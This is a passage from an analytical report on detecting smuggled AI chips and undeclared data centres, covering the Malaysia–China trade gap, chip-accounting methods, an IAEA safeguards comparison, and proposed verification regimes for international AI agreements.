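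A small gap would not show that the records were accurate either, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the cumulative gap between Chinese and US trade records at 1.3% for 2018 to 2024, but warns that this total hides a break in the pattern.

### From dollars to chips

The gap of $3.2 billion has to be converted into chips before anyone can compare it with a data centre. Customs categories for computers do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones, so the calculation starts by assuming that the whole gap consists of AI servers. Then

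H100-equivalents = value of the gap ÷ price per H100-equivalent

Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases gives several possible prices. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The second largest concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported many more Nvidia chips than Nvidia later found at its sites. Applying the prices from these and other cases to the Malaysian gap gives the following results:

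| Basis for the price | Price per H100-equivalent | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two smaller cases involving only H100s | $25,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| Chinese resale market, mid-2025 | $22,700 | 77,000 | 141,000 |
| Supermicro case, half B200s | $17,700 | 102,000 | 180,000 |
| Megaspeed case, 80% B200s | $15,300 | 94,000 | 209,000 |

Chip counts and computing capacity can move in opposite directions, because newer chips cost more each but less per operation. If half of the gap were ordinary servers, every result would halve.

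The gap therefore represents at most about 210,000 H100-equivalents, or 14% of the trend baseline for December 2026. If all of that capacity were in a single building, it would be larger than any known Chinese site, but a test based on the world's largest data centre would not detect it.

### Shipment records and serial numbers

Records of individual shipments sometimes show which company bought a server or whether it contained restricted chips, which national totals cannot show. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Together they were worth $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the Malaysian gap.

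Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains that C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips. The true total could therefore be far higher. A single Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of the chips on one day in March 2025. Some valuable shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, and their declared values were suspiciously round numbers. These oddities help investigators choose which shipments to examine, but a missing entry can also be an honest mistake.

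Seizures also show only a small part of the trade. Malaysian customs valued the 30 servers at $12.2 million, about $407,000 each. It had seized 72 others in June. At the same price, all 102 would be worth $41 million, or 1.3% of the gap.

Serial numbers provide much stronger evidence about particular chips. In November 2026 the Taiwanese company Gigabyte confirmed that it had delivered a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips, found in a Shanghai data centre, to a Malaysian buyer in late 2025. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte had obtained the export permits and the buyer had agreed not to resell to restricted destinations. Gigabyte asked the buyer for an explanation. The serial numbers proved that the rack in Shanghai was the one sold to Malaysia, but they could be checked only after someone had found it.

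### Accounting for chips

An investigator could instead begin with every chip a company or country has acquired and ask where each one is now:

chips unaccounted for = opening stock + production + purchases − sales − losses − closing stock

Megaspeed, for example, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to a news investigation that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued servers at Megaspeed's sites containing the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. That leaves about 50,000 chips uncatalogued, or 37% of the total, which Epoch AI converts to 111,000 H100-equivalents.

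The missing chips could have gone to China, or they might have been in a warehouse, on the way to a site, or at one Nvidia had not visited. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in to its* (2026). In Epoch AI's model, the number of chips Megaspeed diverted can be as low as zero.

Chip accounting for the whole of China is much less certain. Epoch AI adds up alleged diversions of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China had legally imported or made itself. It then has to guess how much smuggling went undetected. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 350,000 if investigators had found 80% of all smuggling, and 2.8 million if they had found 10%. After allowing for false allegations and failed deliveries, Epoch AI gets a median estimate of 530,000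 from this method.

Epoch AI's second method multiplies the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two methods gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Malaysian gap could account for 19–32% of the combined median, depending on the price used to convert it into chips, but adding it to Epoch AI's estimate would probably count some chips twice.

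Even a perfect count of chips in China would omit those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. The location and owner of a data centre in Malaysia, for example, may be publicly known even if the users of its chips are not.

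### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses a similar balance for plutonium and uranium. It calls the result "material unaccounted for". The figure is rarely zero even if nobody has taken anything, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the equipment. Inspectors therefore compare it with the measurement error.

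Suppose the error has a standard deviation of σ and the inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. They should raise an alarm when the missing amount exceeds 1.645σ. For a theft to have a 95% chance of triggering it, the amount stolen must be another 1.645σ above that level:

detectable loss = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 1%, σ is 80 kg and the detectable loss is 263 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. A yearly balance could therefore miss enough for about 30 bombs, so inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and visits.

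By the same rule, chip accounts based on estimated purchases can reliably detect only large amounts of hidden capacity. For the large buyer considered earlier, errors in sales and installation times came to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If that is the standard deviation, the company would have to hide 3.9 million before the chance of detection reached 95%. That is more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2.

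But chips are easier to count than plutonium. Each has a serial number, so an inspector with the owner's list could choose some at random and ask to see them. If a fraction f of the chips is missing, a sample of n finds at least one missing chip with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 37% of the listed chips were missing, as in the Megaspeed figures, checking seven at random would give a 96% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. If 1% were missing, checking 299 would give a 95% chance, whether the list contained 50,000 chips or 5 million. Nuclear inspectors can use a similar method for sealed fuel rods, but not for plutonium dissolved in a tank. Inspectors cannot use this method to find chips that the owner never listed.

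Accounting for chips also poses a problem that plutonium does not, because owners may scrap or resell chips after a few years, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. If owners discarded 5% of the world's chips in a year and investigators assumed 3%, the estimate of remaining chips would be too high by about 400,000 H100-equivalents, based on the 20.2 million that companies had bought by the end of 2025. Inspectors could avoid this error by requiring owners to keep broken chips or prove they had destroyed them.

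There is also no reliable starting inventory of AI chips. Countries that accept full IAEA safeguards declare their nuclear material at the start, and inspectors check the declaration, but nobody made a similar declaration for AI chips. Epoch AI could not trace an owner for 4.5 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Computing also has no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for plutonium, because the amount that would be dangerous depends on training methods, which keep improving.

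### Proposals for finding undeclared sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on AI development. Five would not require the suspected country's cooperation: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three involve inspecting data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The other two would build location tracking or automatic reporting into the chips.

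Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging an especially promising form of remote sensing because the heat from computers is hard to hide. They expect energy monitoring, which would estimate a site's computing capacity from its electricity supply, to reveal only large violations. If an investigator did not know which chips a site used, 100 MW of IT power could correspond to anything from 48,000 H100-equivalents, at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger campus, to 124,000, at that of Stargate Abilene.

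They are too confident about customs data when they write that a sudden surge in chip imports, far beyond what a region's declared sites need, would indicate a violation. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion in March 2025. Tom's Hardware considered whether the cause was a growing data centre industry in Malaysia or smuggling to China, but it could have been both. Without an accurate list of Malaysian data centres and their chips, nobody could tell how much of the surge was beyond what those sites needed.

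Whistleblowers can sometimes provide information that is missing from trade figures and images. Wasil and colleagues cite the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people shared $83 million after helping to expose misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch. An engineer at a hidden data centre would know what chips it has and what it is used for, but might face much greater danger for reporting it than a banker who reports misconduct.

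Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into checking the declared uses of AI chips and checking that there are no undeclared ones. The second part covers both unexplained use of known data centres and hidden sites. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
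- sensors that measure properties such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues argue that any one layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. They treat satellite images and other public information only as supplements. Their plan covers uses of thousands of chips over several months, so it would not interfere with small users.

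Some layers are closer to ready than others. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could circumvent the three technical layers until substantial further research is done. Sensors and data taps also work only on chips whose location is known, so ruling out hidden sites would require another source, such as a register of chips.

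Such a register is central to the draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in 2025. Countries would register their AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. A single server with eight B300s is equivalent to about 20 H100s, which is above the agreement's threshold of 16, so the requirement would cover many small companies and universities. The low threshold would make it much harder to hide a large site by splitting it into smaller ones, but inspectors would have to deal with far more owners.

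Governments and companies already use some of these checks:

| Check | Position in late 2026 | What broader use would require |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and public trade data | Anyone can use them | No agreement |
| Tracing by serial number | Manufacturers can trace chips that somebody has found | A shared register of owners |
| Location trackers | The United States has reportedly hidden some in shipments | Cooperation from manufacturers, and an agreement if other countries are to trust the data |
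| Records of chips and power use | Malaysia plans to require them from data centres | National laws or an agreement |
| On-site inspection | Nvidia checks some customers | Permission from the owner or host country |
| Data taps and sensors for verification | Under research | Working devices and an agreement |
| Compulsory registration and consolidation | A proposal | An agreement |

Inspections by a manufacturer may not prevent smuggling. One $120 million order was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit by Nvidia staff, according to an investigation that Epoch AI quotes, but Epoch AI includes the order in its list of smuggling cases. The visit was meant to ensure that the equipment was properly installed. To prevent smuggling, an inspector would also have to ask who owned the chips and return later to check that they were still there.

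Export licences can create reporting duties without an international agreement. A US rule issued in November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China, and certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at about 750.

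The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It gives "undeclared" a specific legal meaning for those shipments, but it cannot require China to report chips Huawei makes. Enforcement also depends on local law. The Associated Press reports that Malaysia has required permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips since 2025. This is hard to reconcile with The Rakyat Post's report that the government admits it has no specific law to stop their re-export.

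### Tracking chips or tracking buildings

Searching for buildings makes most sense for the largest sites, because their owners would have to hide a long construction project and an enormous power supply, perhaps from several countries' intelligence agencies. Finding such a site does not require an agreement or a record of every chip sold.

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking the chips because an owner could spread capacity over smaller sites that escape this kind of search. Much of the disagreement depends on how large a site has to be to matter. Satellite images and power records would probably be enough to find a secret site on the scale of Colossus 2. Aguirre's proposed limit of about 50,000 H100s is in the range where Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites, so enforcing it would also require evidence about chips.

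New chips are easier to track because a few companies design them and TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. A register could record each chip as it left the factory. Chips sold before the register began might never be recorded, but if the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.5x a year, they would make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two.

Owners could still hide many old chips even as their share falls. The world may now have about 40 million H100-equivalents, and an owner who kept 1% of them off the register would have 400,000. China's chip factories could add more unless inspectors had access to them. For the next few years, a register would be most useful for finding new capacity, and investigators would still need to search for buildings that might contain older or smuggled chips.

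### Combining evidence

Suppose three independent checks each have a 30% chance of missing a hidden site. The chance that all three miss it is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

Now suppose each check still misses 30% of sites, but a third of those failures have a shared cause, such as a false register that all three rely on. There is then a 10% chance that every check fails together. When the register is correct, each check must have a 22% chance of failing to keep its overall rate at 30%. The chance of missing the site becomes

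0.10 + 0.90 × 0.22^3 = 11%

Six independent checks would reduce the chance of a miss to below 0.1%, but six that share this weakness would still leave it at 10%. An additional check therefore helps much more if it doesn't use the same register. Baker and colleagues' layers would be most valuable if each found sites in a different way.

Epoch AI's two estimates of smuggling raise the same problem. Five cases appear in both the diversion data and the resale data. The chips in the Supermicro case may also overlap with those that journalists found on the Chinese market in 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates have standard deviations of about 0.66 and 0.70. The standard deviation of their average is

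½ × √(0.66² + 0.70² + 2ρ × 0.66 × 0.70)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is zero, the average has a 90% interval that extends by a factor of 2.2 in each direction. If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 2.6, and the interval around 660,000 would run from about 250,000 to 1.7 million. The published interval is somewhat narrower, though the larger uncertainty is how much smuggling nobody has found.

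Shared sources can be harder to spot when different organisations publish the figures. Epoch AI and C4ADS both report that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, but both took the figure from news reports. A Federal Reserve (2026) chart of AI clusters cannot confirm Epoch AI's estimates, because Epoch AI supplied the data. Federal Reserve staff treat the chart's Chinese figures as lower bounds. An analyst should multiply likelihood ratios only for evidence that has separate origins.

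The evidence about the rack in Shanghai is more independent of the trade figures, because it comes from a serial number and a manufacturer's delivery records. It confirms that at least some restricted servers went from Malaysia to China. But the rack's 72 chips are less than 0.1% of the number the gap could represent, so they support the explanation without confirming its scale.

Recent restrictions may provide a better test of what caused the Malaysian gap. After the new American licensing rules took effect on 19 November, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia and three neighbouring countries. If smuggled AI servers caused most of the gap, China's recorded server imports from Malaysia should fall once dealers have sold their existing stock. If the gap came from how ordinary servers were routed or classified, most of it should remain. A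 fall would be ambiguous if Chinese importers had also begun to hide their purchases, which is possible because China now discourages companies from buying American AI chips.
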